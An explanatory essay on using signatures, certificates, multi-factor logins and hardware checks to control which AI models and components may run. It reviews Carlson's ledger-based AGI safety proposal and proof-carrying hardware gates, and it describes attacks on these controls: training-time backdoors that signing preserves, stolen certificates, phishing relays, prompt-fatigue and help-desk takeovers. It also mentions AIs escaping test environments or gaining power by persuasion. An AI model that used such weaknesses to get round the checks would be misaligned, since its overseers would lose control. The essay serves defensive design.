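# Using cryptographic identity, multi-factor authentication and hardware identifiers to control which AI components may run

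## Keys, signatures, certificates and login factors

Cryptographic identity control governs AI systems by settling in advance which of their components may run. A component is any part that someone can approve or refuse separately, such as a chip, a program, a file of model weights or a running AI agent (a model that takes actions through tools and accounts). Each component gets an identity that a machine can check. Only approved components run, and a log records what ran and on whose order. Most of the technology is old and was not developed for AI. Browsers and operating systems routinely use it to check websites and software updates, and the certificate format behind much of it dates from 1988.

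Suppose a hospital's server receives a request to load a language model that drafts discharge letters. The model is in a folder of forty files, including the weights (the numbers that training produced) and some configuration files. The folder is labeled Harrow 2.1, after an imaginary developer, Harrow Labs, and a version number. The hospital has approved only Harrow 2.1, but anyone could have typed that label. The label is an identifier, which names one component but doesn't by itself prove that the folder contains it.

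### Hashes and signatures

The server can start by computing a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the login standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a hash function as one that maps an input of any length to an output of fixed length. The function must also be one-way, so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a hash chosen beforehand, and collision-resistant, so that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash whether the file holds one page or a hundred gigabytes. Collisions must exist because there are more possible files than possible hashes, so the security depends on nobody being able to find one.

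If the hospital already has the correct hashes for Harrow 2.1, and got them by a route it trusts, comparing them with the hashes of the files it received is enough. But version 2.2 will need new hashes, and if those arrive in the same download as the files, anyone who swaps the files can swap the hashes too.

A digital signature avoids this problem. Harrow generates a key pair, two mathematically related numbers, then keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a file m, Harrow computes the hash H(m) and uses the private key to compute a signature s from it. Anyone with the public key can check s against H(m), and the check succeeds only if s was made from that hash with the matching private key. Computing the private key from the public key is infeasible, so publishing the public key doesn't let anyone else sign as Harrow.

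A model is a bundle of files, and signing each one separately would let an attacker mix genuine files from different releases. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that avoids this problem by having the developer list every file with its hash in one manifest and sign the manifest as a whole. *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the PyPI download page for an early version of the software, describes verifying the signature first, then recomputing the hashes of the files and comparing them with the signed ones. The server can't trust the hashes in the manifest until it has verified the signature. NVIDIA already uses this format to sign every version of the models it hosts in its NGC Catalog, a public library of AI software.

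### Certificates and the root of trust

The server now needs Harrow's public key, and the earlier problem returns because a public key alone doesn't show who owns it. An attacker can generate a new key pair, sign doctored weights with it and publish the public key under the name "Harrow Labs". If the server uses that key, the signature on the doctored weights will verify.

The key still needs to be reliably linked to a name. A certificate does this with a signed statement that the public key belongs to a named person or component. A certificate authority (CA) signs the statement and is responsible for first checking that the applicant really is Harrow Labs. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) sets out the format that the internet uses. The certificate holds the names of the subject and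 issuer, the public key, a serial number and the dates between which it is valid. The CA's signature covers all of these fields, so Harrow can send its certificate over an untrusted network along with the model.

Checking the CA's signature requires the CA's public key, which may itself need checking, so the chain of checks must end at a key the server already trusts. Harrow's certificate may come from a small CA, whose own certificate comes from a bigger one, whose key someone has already installed on the server. That last key is the root of trust. The server accepts it without further proof, and every other check depends on it. The IETF, which writes internet standards, calls it a trust anchor. Chains are necessary because a machine starts with only a limited number of CA keys.

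T1T's *Certificate Chain and Certification Path Validation* restates four conditions that the standard sets for a chain:

- the trust anchor issued the first certificate;
- the subject of each certificate is the issuer of the next;
- the last certificate is the one in question, here Harrow's;
- every certificate in the chain was valid at the relevant time.

Certificates also have a field that marks the subject as a CA or an end user. Without this field, Harrow could use its own key to issue a certificate in a competitor's name, and the chain would appear valid. Together, the organisations, certificates and rules are called public-key infrastructure (PKI).

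Certificate checks depend on that short list of installed keys. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) reports that Microsoft's antivirus program mistook the root certificates of DigiCert, a global CA, for malware and removed them from some Windows machines. On a machine without the root, any chain that depends on it fails, even if the software is genuine.

The hospital could do without a CA. The model-signing format also accepts bare keys, so an engineer could get Harrow's public key in person and install it directly. That removes one organisation that might make a mistake, but the hospital must then keep its own list of keys and find out for itself when one can no longer be trusted. This may well be the better choice for a single supplier, but it becomes tedious with fifty.

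### Expiry and revocation

If a thief copies Harrow's private key in the fifth month of its certificate's one-year term, Harrow tells its CA, and the CA revokes the certificate, withdrawing it before it expires. Cooper and colleagues also give more ordinary reasons for revocation, such as a change of name or an employee leaving.

Revocation doesn't change the files, the signature or the certificate, so they all still pass the mathematical checks. The server can detect a revocation only by checking for it, usually in a certificate revocation list, which is a dated and signed list of the serial numbers of certificates the CA has withdrawn. CAs publish these lists at intervals, and a new entry appears in the next issue, so Cooper and colleagues warn that notice of a revocation may take up to an hour, a day or a week to arrive. During that time the thief can sign a poisoned model as Harrow and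 the hospital will load it. Querying the CA's status service online shortens the delay but requires trusting that service too.

Revocation also affects files that Harrow signed with the same key before the theft, such as version 2.1. The server can't determine from the signature alone whether Harrow made it in January or the thief made it in June, and a date inside the file doesn't help because a thief can write any date. Harrow can sign the untouched files again with a new key, or it can arrange beforehand for an outside record of its signatures. Sigstore, a set of open signing tools and services, provides such a record. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the check includes confirming that the signature appears in a transparency log, a record that anyone can inspect and that can only grow.

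Short validity periods limit how long a stolen key is useful, but they do little against someone who can get another certificate. TechRadar's *Microsoft takes down 'Fox Tempest' cybercrime service* describes a group that used Microsoft's signing service to obtain more than a thousand certificates, allegedly under identities stolen from people in the United States and Canada. Each certificate lasted 72 hours, which the group chose to lower its chance of being spotted. Windows at first treated the signed malware as legitimate software. Microsoft revoked the certificates and disrupted the operation in May 2026, but the failure came earlier, when the issuer accepted the allegedly stolen identities.

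In the DigiCert breach, the failure came at a later step, the delivery of certificates to real customers. On 2 April 2026 an attacker opened a chat with DigiCert's support staff and sent a malicious file disguised as a customer's screenshot, which infected two support computers. The attacker could then see customer accounts as support staff see them, including the initialisation codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. The Hacker News' *GoldenEyeDog Subgroup Linked to DigiCert Breach and Code-Signing Certificate Theft* (2026) quotes DigiCert as saying that a code together with an approved order was "functionally sufficient" to collect the certificate. The attackers used the certificates, which were technically valid, to sign malware.

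DigiCert contained the first compromised computer within 24 hours but missed the second for almost two weeks. It revoked 60 certificates, 27 of them tied to the attacker, all within 24 hours of discovery. That is quick, but it doesn't include the time before discovery, and Help Net Security notes that 11 of the 27 came to light because outsiders reported malware that carried them.

### Login factors

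All of this assumes that only Harrow can use Harrow's private key. In practice, an employee logs in to a signing system to use it, so the signature is about as trustworthy as the login. The password, key, token or other proof the employee logs in with is called a credential.

Credentials draw on three kinds of proof, or factors: something the user knows, something the user has and a physical trait of the user. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) needs at least two different kinds. NIST's *Digital Identity Model* gives the standard example of a login that doesn't qualify, a PIN plus a password, which is still single-factor because the user knows both. The rule exists because two secrets tend to be stolen together. An employee who types a password into a fake login page will type in the PIN too, whereas stealing a password and a device from the employee's pocket usually takes two separate efforts.

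NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* classifies a one-time code as something the user has, even though the user types it like a password, because the code shows possession of the device that generated it. A printed list of recovery codes is also something the user has. A fingerprint counts only when used with a physical device. A single device can supply two factors if it stores a key and unlocks only with the owner's fingerprint. Two factors of different kinds can still be weak, and some factors are much more vulnerable to fake login pages than others.

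Combining login factors doesn't help if an employee willingly shares their credentials. Temoshok and colleagues say that their protections address credential theft, and that very few technical controls can detect or prevent deliberate sharing.

### Four checks that are easy to confuse

Identification, authentication, authorisation and attestation answer different questions, and a component can pass one and fail the next.

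Identification establishes which component or person is in question, while authentication proves that the component is what it is presented as. For example, a stranger might send the hospital a folder with Harrow's name on it and a copy of Harrow's certificate, which is easy to copy because certificates are public. The server can identify Harrow as the developer the folder is supposed to come from, but authentication fails because the signature does not verify under the key in the certificate.

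Next, Harrow releases version 3.0 with a valid signature, an unbroken certificate chain and no revocation, so authentication succeeds. The hospital has tested only version 2.1, so that is the only version on its allow-list (a list of approved components, with everything else refused). Authorisation, the decision about what an authenticated person or component may do, therefore fails, as it should. A server that loads anything with a valid signature skips this step. DigiCert's portal did limit what authenticated support staff could do, but not enough. It stopped them from managing orders but showed them codes that anyone could use to collect what had been ordered.

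Now suppose the model is 2.1 and the engineer who gives the order is authorised to load it. Harrow ships its weights encrypted and checks the machine that will run them before releasing the decryption key. In a process called attestation, the server's hardware sends a signed report of its own identity and the software it has loaded, which that software can't forge. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* divides the work among three roles: the device produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party decides whether to trust the device. Here the report shows an operating system that nobody at the hospital approved, so attestation fails and Harrow withholds the key even though the engineer is authorised to load the model.

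Package registries also use the word "attestation" for signed statements about how a piece of software was built. These describe the file's history and contain no information about the machine that will run it.

### What a valid signature proves

If the signature and the certificate chain are valid, the hospital knows that someone able to use the private key behind Harrow's certificate signed this manifest, and that none of the forty files has changed since. The hospital can usually assume that the signer was Harrow, as long as the CA did its checks and Harrow kept control of its key.

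The signature doesn't show that the files are current. Temoshok and colleagues point out that digital signatures don't protect against replay, the re-sending of an old but genuine message. An attacker could similarly give the server last year's release of a model, which still has a valid signature but contains a flaw that Harrow has since fixed.

A signature also does not show that the files are safe. In May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious packages under the real identity of TanStack, a software project whose packages other developers build on. SLSA (2026), a project that writes standards for proving how software was built, reports that the packages carried signed statements of origin pointing to the correct source repository and build process. The statements were accurate because the attackers had got malicious code into TanStack's own release process, which then produced the packages.

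The same can happen to a model. Google (2025), announcing the first stable version of the model-signing software, promises that users can trust a signed model, assuming nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. That is a large assumption, because Google itself calls model weights uninspectable. A backdoor introduced during training gets signed with the rest of the model, and the signature then protects it from tampering.

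Even without an attacker, Harrow may have signed, in good faith, a model that invents drug doses. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung observe in *AI Identity* (2026) that the same weights can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. They also note that model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training and test results, have no cryptographic tie to the model that is running. Harrow could sign its card too, which would establish who wrote it but not whether it is true. Finding that out takes testing, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that for the most capable systems it also takes independent auditors with access to what the developer doesn't publish.

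## The 2019 proposal and the argument behind it

Companies mostly use these checks to keep out tampered software. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (Carlson, 2019) proposes using them to stop artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Carlson means superhuman AI, from harming people. She fears that such an AI could improve itself faster than anyone could intervene, so the rules about which components it may use would have to be in place beforehand and enforced automatically. Most of these rules would run on a distributed ledger, a shared record, such as a blockchain, that the parties keeping it must agree to before anything is added.

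She started from published lists of the ways in which AI could become dangerous. For each danger she looked for measures that would remove it or make it less likely, and she kept adding measures until they covered most of the lists. She calls the measures axioms, though they are closer to design requirements than to self-evident truths. Carlson's preprint of February 2019 has eleven, and the journal version adds a twelfth:

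1. licences, traded on a market, for access to AGI technology;
2. ethics (an AI's basic values), stored openly on a ledger so that nobody can alter, forge or delete them;
3. morality, defined as using no force or fraud, also stored on a ledger;
4. a control structure for behaviour, with those values at its root;
5. unique ID codes for hardware and software;
6. a configuration item, which lets a component set itself up automatically;
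7. identity checks using MFA, PKI and a ledger;
8. smart contracts, programs on a ledger that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically;
9. decentralised applications, software that runs across a network with no central operator;
10. an audit trail of component use, stored on a ledger;
11. social ostracism, which means denying resources to an AI that misbehaves;
12. game theory, used to design incentives for AIs to cooperate and communicate truthfully.

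The axioms on licences, ID codes, configuration items, identity checks and the audit trail provide most of the identity control. Most of the others deal with what an AI values or how AIs bargain with one another.

### From ID codes to an audit trail

Carlson proposes an ID code for every critical AI component and compares these codes to the numbers that people already attach to property, such as the book and page of a recorded deed or the identification number of a car. Such a code is only an identifier, so a barcode copied from an approved chip onto another chip would scan just as well. Carlson doesn't explain how to tie the code to the component. A hash would do this for a file, but nobody can hash a chip, so a chip needs a physical feature or protected secret that is hard to copy.

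The configuration item comes from business planning for disasters and equipment failures. Carlson describes it as an algorithm and a set of parameters that a component carries so that it and the rest of the system can detect each other's requirements and report errors. In her proposal, the exchange between a component and the system it joins also becomes a smart contract, and the configuration item must be able to refuse activation or shut the component down if any party detects a breach. The conditions could include a record of safety tests or a supplier's declaration describing the software.

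Carlson models this on cell division, where checkpoints hold the cell back until it passes a series of tests. The hospital's copy of Harrow 2.1 would likewise stay off until Harrow, the hospital and anyone else with a stake in the contract had cleared it. This is safer than letting the model run until someone raises an alarm, because a missing record stops the model. Carlson doesn't discuss the drawback that any one of those parties, or an attacker who impersonates one, could switch off a model that doctors rely on.

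Licences and contracts have to name people, so they require identity checks. Carlson thinks few readers would dispute the need for multi-factor authentication on nuclear launch codes, and she wants similar protection for dangerous AI. At first, people would prove their identity with faces, fingerprints, voices and text messages. She expects AI to get better at faking these, for instance with synthetic speech, so the checks would have to improve. For certificates, she would keep the standard X.509 fields but replace the certificate authority with a ledger, to make forgery and bribery harder.

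A ledger can make it hard to change a certificate after it is issued, but somebody still has to check the applicant first. That check failed in the Fox Tempest case. Carlson doesn't say who would check applicants.

The audit trail records each use of a critical component, such as an algorithm that lets an AI reprogram itself. Investigators could then find out whether the user had permission and which component failed. Carlson calls a trail stored on a ledger "hack-free", which is a strong claim for any computer system.

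These measures only work together. Suppose Harrow licenses a self-programming algorithm to one laboratory. The licence has to specify the algorithm, which requires an ID code, and the licensee, which requires an identity check. Before the algorithm starts, the configuration item checks both against the licence, and the audit trail then records the code, the user and the time. Without the ID code, the audit trail would not identify which algorithm the laboratory ran, and it would record any name the user typed if there were no identity check.

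Carlson prefers market licences to government ones, which she thinks are vulnerable to corruption and special interests. She concedes that either kind may slow progress and shut out people who pose no danger. She replies that AGI could be at least as dangerous as nuclear or biological weapons, since it could come to control them. This argument supports restricting access equally well whoever issues the licences, and Carlson accepts that a state or mixed system could work.

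### Dropping one axiom at a time

Carlson claims that her axioms are both necessary and sufficient for safe AGI. She tests whether each is necessary by leaving it out and looking for a failure. Without ID codes, nobody can specify a component in order to restrict access to it, or trace a failure to the component that caused it. This is her most convincing result because it applies to any system of permissions, with or without a ledger.

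Some of the other results are much weaker. One result of leaving out the configuration item is only a "lessened ability" to detect faulty hardware and software. For market licensing, one of the two failures she lists is that governments would issue the licences corruptly, which is an objection to a rival system. When she leaves out the audit trail, she removes both the log and the ledger, so the test can't show that the log has to be on a ledger. A well-protected ordinary log might restore most of what she says would be lost.

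The test also doesn't establish whether the twelve axioms are enough, since all twelve could be necessary and others still be missing.

Carlson also suggests that ID codes, identity checks and game theory, along with a ledger for transparency, "may suffice" to generate the other axioms. She cites a simulation in which agents evolved cooperation once they inherited a type and could see one another's types, which is a simple form of identification. If she is right, licences and audit trails would emerge from incentives and wouldn't need their own axioms. She adds that proving this may be intractable.

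### The argument in five premises

Carlson never sets out the case for identity control as a single argument, but her axioms imply one. Its conclusion is that AI components run only as their approvers intended, and that any departure comes to light. This requires five premises:

1. Whoever approves a component is who they claim to be.
2. Each component has an identity that no other can pass off as its own.
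3. Every machine able to run the component checks for approval and refuses to run it without one.
4. The record of use is complete, unaltered and read.
5. Holders of valid credentials use them only as authorised.

If premise 1 is false, someone who steals an engineer's login can approve a poisoned model, and the approval will pass every later check. If premise 2 is false, an attacker can replace the approved component with a different one without changing the approval.

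The word "every" makes premise 3 especially demanding. Someone who has copied a model's weights needs only one machine that doesn't check. The configuration item doesn't solve this, because whoever controls the machine may be able to remove or ignore it.

It is also hard to get existing protections adopted. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that engineers have known most of the techniques for building largely secure computers since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, where a program can use only the resources for which it holds an unforgeable token. But a multi-trillion-dollar software industry already rests on less secure foundations, and they expect companies to respond to a major breach by putting even more effort into their current methods. That is discouraging for a scheme that needs a new check on every machine capable of running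 advanced AI.

Premise 4 matters when one of the other premises fails, because the record is how anyone would find out. The record doesn't keep anything from running, and even a perfect one is useless if nobody reads it. Premise 5 is about people who pass every identity check because they are who they claim to be. Stronger authentication does little to stop them, and Carlson's own table doesn't list identity checks among the remedies for sabotage by someone with access.

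The full conclusion holds only if all five premises do. If each had an independent 95% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be about 77%. The odds are worse in a real attack, because an attacker can look for the weakest premise and concentrate on it.

Even if all five hold, the approved model may be unsafe, so the argument relies on somebody else to have tested it properly.

### Evidence and concessions

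Carlson's paper presents a high-level design, without an implementable protocol, experiments, simulations or a proof that the axioms are sufficient. She defines "ensuring" safety as reducing the probability of each danger as far as possible. Without a formal proof, she thinks extensive simulations may be the realistic way to gain confidence.

The publication of Carlson's paper adds little to the case that the scheme would work. The journal released two short, anonymous peer reviews, mostly about presentation. The first reviewer asked for clearer objectives, better organisation, more detailed results and less use of the first person. The second wanted an outline and a corrected subheading. Neither questioned a security claim. The journal accepted the paper 32 days after receiving it, and the published text still refers to two of the axioms by the wrong numbers.

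Carlson acknowledges several gaps. She sees "no solution" to some military and criminal uses of AI in certain circumstances, such as when the attacker already has the means. Her axioms don't guarantee that people will keep their jobs, and a sufficiently persuasive AI could still gain power through deals that people freely accept. The axioms also don't by themselves deal with a singleton, a single AI that dominates everyone else, so she proposes requiring many AIs, perhaps 500 in each generation, to agree before any of them can unlock the technology for the next.

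Two years later, *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposed that people use interactive proofs to question an AGI, and that each generation of AGI question the next in the same way. In an interactive proof, a weaker party questions a stronger one that it doesn't trust. For example, a colour-blind person can test someone's claim that two wallets differ in colour by repeatedly hiding them, switching them at random and asking which is which. Someone who is bluffing has a one-half chance of being right each time, so the chance of passing k rounds is 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million after twenty. Carlson also describes a gate where an AI presents its identity credentials and a smart contract compares its ethics module with a reference copy on a ledger. If they match, the AI may leave its test environment or use restricted technology. As with a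 valid signature, a match doesn't show that the module is any good. Carlson says people can't yet describe ethics precisely enough for such tests in general, and she calls her methods "necessary but not sufficient".

### Demanding a proof before code runs

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, propose that the machine check what a program will do, regardless of who approved it. People, with help from AI, would write an exact specification of what the program must and must not do. An AI would then write the program and a mathematical proof that it meets the specification. The hardware would check the proof and refuse to run the program if the proof is missing or wrong.

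The program's author doesn't need to be trustworthy, because even a very intelligent AI can't produce a valid proof of something false. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is fast. A checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. People would need to understand the specification and the checker, but not the proof.

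This could close the gap left by the five premises, because a component would have to be provably safe in some specified respect before it could run. Identity would still be needed. To save time, the operating system would remember which programs it had already checked, and recognising one again takes something like a hash. Users would also need to know that a chip really does check proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which a hidden capacitor opened a backdoor in a chip. The proposal would also still depend on premise 3, since they want all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware to be legally required to build in the check.

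Some of the controls they propose resemble Carlson's configuration item. A program could carry an expiry date that the chip's clock enforces, or a chip could measure its location and run only in permitted places. A chip could also require a steady supply of short-lived cryptographic tokens, an idea they credit to Anthony Aguirre. A regulator could then stop issuing the tokens to shut down every system that depended on them.

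The main obstacle is that current AI models would fail the check. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful programs with proofs "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify easily. AI would have to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code, either by writing the code directly or by analysing the network's internal computations. They admit that some parts of the plan don't yet exist. They also worry that an AI may need to reach the level of AGI before it can turn all its knowledge into code, by which time it might be too late.

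Writing verified programs has already become easier. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that AI succeeds 82% of the time in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. But people still have to decide what to prove. *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that a proof only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the mathematical model matches the real world.

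For example, Tegmark and Omohundro would have DNA synthesis machines operate only with a proof of safety. According to *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a critique on the AI Alignment Forum, predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the virus and the human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single very simple cell for twenty minutes. A reader replies to the critique that the proposal includes narrower guarantees, such as a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. That seems achievable for listed pathogens, but it wouldn't cover dangerous sequences that nobody has thought to list.

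Tegmark and Omohundro nevertheless call their approach the only path to controllable AGI. They argue from a theorem by Kurt Gödel that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. But a safe program might have a proof too long for anyone to discover, so failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds that every sound verification system has cases it can't certify, however much computing power it has. If some of those cases are safe, hardware that requires proofs will block harmless programs, which would make it less useful but no less safe.

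Proofs are most promising for narrow properties of software. Tegmark and Omohundro note that it is quite easy to write a specification stating that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. One working example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a formal proof of its security. Peterson and colleagues report that it withstood a simulated attack that no other software had survived, though they point out that the proof assumes an accurate model of the hardware. For now, proofs may be more useful for the software that checks credentials than for the AI models themselves.

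## Checking the person who gives the order

The argument's first premise is that whoever approves a component is who they claim to be. Suppose Ines, an engineer, approves releases at Harrow Labs. She logs in to the signing system and orders it to sign the manifest for version 2.2, and every hospital that trusts Harrow's key will accept the files. An attacker who can log in as Ines can give the same order without stealing the key or breaking any cryptography.

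Passwords leak, so security depends heavily on the second factor. One-time codes, push prompts and passkeys are common choices, but they differ greatly in how well they protect a user who lands on a fake login page.

### Codes, prompts and passkeys

An app that generates one-time codes shares a secret key with the login server. Both combine the key with the current time, using a hash function or something similar, and shorten the result to as few as six digits. Ines types the code from her phone, and the server compares it with its own. NIST requires the time value to change at least every two minutes and the server to accept each code only once. A six-digit code has a million possible values, and the server must disable the app's access after at most 100 failures in a row, so a guesser has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

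An attacker with a fake login page doesn't need to guess. If Ines types her password and code into a copy of Harrow's login page at a slightly misspelt address, the attacker's program can enter both on the real page seconds later. The server accepts the code because it is correct, unused and not tied to the page where she typed it. Codes sent by text message have the same weakness, and an attacker who moves Ines's number to another SIM card will receive them directly. The telephone network is the only channel that NIST currently restricts. Organisations that use it must offer an alternative and plan for when it is no longer acceptable.

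With a push prompt, the server sends a notification to Ines's phone and she taps to approve the login. In the simplest version, nothing links her tap to a particular login, so she could approve one that someone else started. NIST therefore requires a short secret to pass between the two devices. For example, the login page might show a number that Ines types into her phone. Showing the number on both screens and asking her to confirm the match isn't enough, because people approve without comparing. Typing the number shows that Ines has a login page in front of her, but it could be an attacker's page displaying a number copied from the real one.

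A passkey replaces the code with a digital signature. When Ines registers, her device generates a key pair for Harrow's login site, keeps the private key and gives the site the public key. At each login the site sends a random challenge, the device signs it, and the site checks the signature. Under WebAuthn, the web standard for such logins, the device selects the private key according to the site's authenticated domain name. A fake page has a different domain name, so the device has no key for it and can't produce the signature that Harrow's site needs. This holds even if Ines believes the fake page is real, which meets NIST's requirement that phishing resistance not depend on the user's vigilance.

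Name-based protection still depends on certificates. An attacker might defeat it by tricking a certificate authority into issuing a certificate for Harrow's real address and redirecting Ines's traffic. NIST considers channel binding more secure. With channel binding, the device signs values unique to one encrypted connection, so the signature is useless on any other. US government smart cards already work this way.

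Many passkeys sync between a user's devices through a cloud provider, so the private key can leave the device that made it. A hardware-bound passkey stays inside a security chip or a separate security key, where other software can't read it. Both kinds resist fake login pages, but only the hardware-bound kind also stops malware from copying the key.

Neither protects what Ines does after logging in. The passkey signs a login challenge, not the model's manifest, so malware on her laptop could wait for her to log in and then submit a different manifest in her name.

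### The right level for a model release

NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* grades logins on a three-step scale, from AAL1 to AAL3.

| Level | What the user needs | Protection from fake pages | Private key | Recommended limit before a new login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One factor | Optional | May leave the device | 30 days |
| AAL2 | Two different factors | The service must offer it | May leave the device | 24 hours, or 1 hour idle |
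| AAL3 | A cryptographic key, plus a password, PIN or biometric | Required | Must stay in protected hardware | 12 hours, or 15 minutes idle |

A password with a one-time code can reach AAL2. A synced passkey can too, but it can't reach AAL3, however well the cloud provider protects it. NIST requires US federal agencies to use phishing-resistant logins for their own staff, contractors and partners, even at AAL2.

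NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* has organisations choose a level for each group of users by asking what an intruder could do with that group's access. AAL3 is for highly sensitive information and for privileged users whose access could lead to a breach that US government rules class as a major incident. The guidance isn't specific to AI, but Ines's job fits this description because one false approval could put a poisoned model in every hospital that trusts Harrow. AAL2 may be enough for colleagues who only read test reports. Anyone who can appoint an approver or reset an approver's login also needs AAL3, because that person can give someone else the same power to approve models that Ines has.

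Harrow should probably also ask for a fresh signature at each approval. Under AAL3 alone, Ines could log in at 9 a.m. and still approve a release at 8 p.m. if she never left the session idle for long.

AAL3 gives very high confidence that the person logging in is the one who registered the key, but it doesn't establish who that person is. NIST grades that separately, with identity assurance levels from IAL1 to IAL3. A fraudster who got a job at Harrow under a false name could log in at AAL3, and so could a friend who borrowed Ines's key and PIN.

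### How much MFA helps

In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Burt and colleagues at Microsoft measured how well multi-factor authentication (MFA) protected business accounts there. Between April and September 2022, specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity and found 1,525 compromised accounts with MFA and 15,195 without it.

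To estimate the totals for all accounts, the researchers borrowed a method that epidemiologists use for events that people underreport. It divides the number of confirmed cases by the share of all cases that they are thought to represent. For accounts with MFA the share was about 2.6%, which turns 1,525 cases into roughly 59,000. The estimated compromise rates were 0.0079% with MFA and 1.0071% without, so the reduction in risk was

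1 − 0.0079/1.0071 ≈ 99.2%.

The paper also reports that more than 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure, but so did about 99% of the accounts without it. The 99.2% reduction is more informative, although it comes from comparing different organisations. Those that turn on MFA probably take other precautions too, which could explain some of the difference.

The scaling step is also hard to follow. Meyer and colleagues describe the 2.6% as the share of a random sample of accounts that specialists reviewed and found compromised. Taken literally, this would mean that over 2% of all accounts with MFA were compromised, more than 250 times the paper's estimate. The figure must refer to something narrower, but Meyer and colleagues don't say what.

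A second test in the same paper is easier to interpret. For 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked, the researchers examined the 30 days before each leak was discovered. In 7,861 cases the account had MFA and an attacker had definitely tried the stolen password. These attackers already had the right password, so without MFA most would presumably have got in. MFA stopped the attacker in 98.6% of these cases, and about 113 accounts were compromised.

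Text messages failed in 1.66% of cases, codes from Microsoft's Authenticator app in 0.99% and notifications from the app in 0.97%. Text messages stopped about 98.3% of attacks and the app about 99.0%, so switching from no second factor to text messages matters far more than switching from text messages to an app. Meyer and colleagues call text messages 40.8% less effective than the app because they compare failure rates. The study has no separate result for passkeys or hardware keys.

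These averages may have little bearing on Ines's case, because most people who try leaked passwords aren't after anyone in particular. Meyer and colleagues also cite *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues, 2019), a Google study of consumer accounts. It found that MFA and other login challenges stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. The 76% figure is probably the better guide here, because someone who wants Harrow's signature on a poisoned model will target the few people who can provide it. However, some of the challenges that figure covers were weaker than those a company would use for a release.

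Both sets of figures are now dated. Meyer and colleagues report that MFA use grew by more than 400% between 2019 and 2022, and attackers gain more from learning to get around MFA as more accounts use it.

### Prompts that don't stop

Someone who has Ines's password but not her phone can start one login after another, each of which sends a prompt to her phone. She may approve one just to make them stop. NIST calls this an authentication fatigue attack. Requiring her to type a number from the login page into her phone defeats the basic version, because she can't see the attacker's screen. The attacker would then have to contact her and talk her into typing the number. NIST also recommends limiting how many prompts a server sends after the last successful login.

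In Microsoft's leaked-password sample, notifications failed no more often than typed codes, so wearing users down with repeated notifications can't have been a major advantage for those attackers in 2022. But attackers with thousands of stolen passwords have little reason to spend an evening on one account, while someone who wants to sign a model in Harrow's name does have a reason to.

Passkeys remove the opportunity almost entirely. The request to sign comes from the computer Ines is using, and if her phone holds the passkey, NIST requires the phone to be physically close to that computer when the two first connect. An attacker elsewhere therefore can't trigger a prompt on her phone.

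### Lost keys and the help desk

People lose security keys, and a company needs some way to let them back in. NIST recognises four general methods of account recovery:

- a recovery code that the user saved earlier;
- a code sent to an address the user has registered;
- a code sent to a trusted contact;
- a repeat of the original identity check.

An organisation can also use a method of its own, such as a conversation with a support agent, if it analyses the risk and documents the choice. Such a method can weaken a strong login. If an attacker phones Harrow's help desk pretending to be Ines, says she has lost her key and persuades the agent to register a new one, the attacker gets a valid AAL3 login. The DigiCert attackers also went through support staff, but they collected certificate codes and didn't reset anyone's login.

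NIST's rules allow recovery to be weaker than login. If the owner's identity was checked only at IAL1 or IAL2, an AAL3 account has the same recovery requirements as an AAL2 account. If it was checked at IAL3, recovery requires the organisation to compare the person with a biometric it collected at an attended, on-site session. Harrow would therefore gain less than it expects from giving hardware keys to approvers whose identity it had checked only at IAL2.

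Reporting a lost key is deliberately easier than replacing it. A single authentication factor is enough to report the loss, because NIST judges that leaving a stolen key active is usually worse than disabling a good one by mistake. That seems right, but someone who knows only Ines's password might be able to disable her key and then call the help desk about the emergency.

Every recovery triggers a notice to the account holder, and AAL3 accounts also require a letter. The letter could take days to arrive, while an attacker could approve a release in minutes. Harrow could allow time for the letter by blocking a replacement key from approving anything for a week. It could also give every approver a spare key to keep in a safe, in line with NIST's advice that users have at least two ways to log in. Recovery requests would then be rare enough for the help desk to insist on seeing the person.

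### Imitated voices and faces

In *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, Carlson forecast that AI would learn to fool both voice and video identity checks. Standard-setters now agree that voice checks aren't good enough, and the July 2025 guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues prohibit voice comparison as a login factor.

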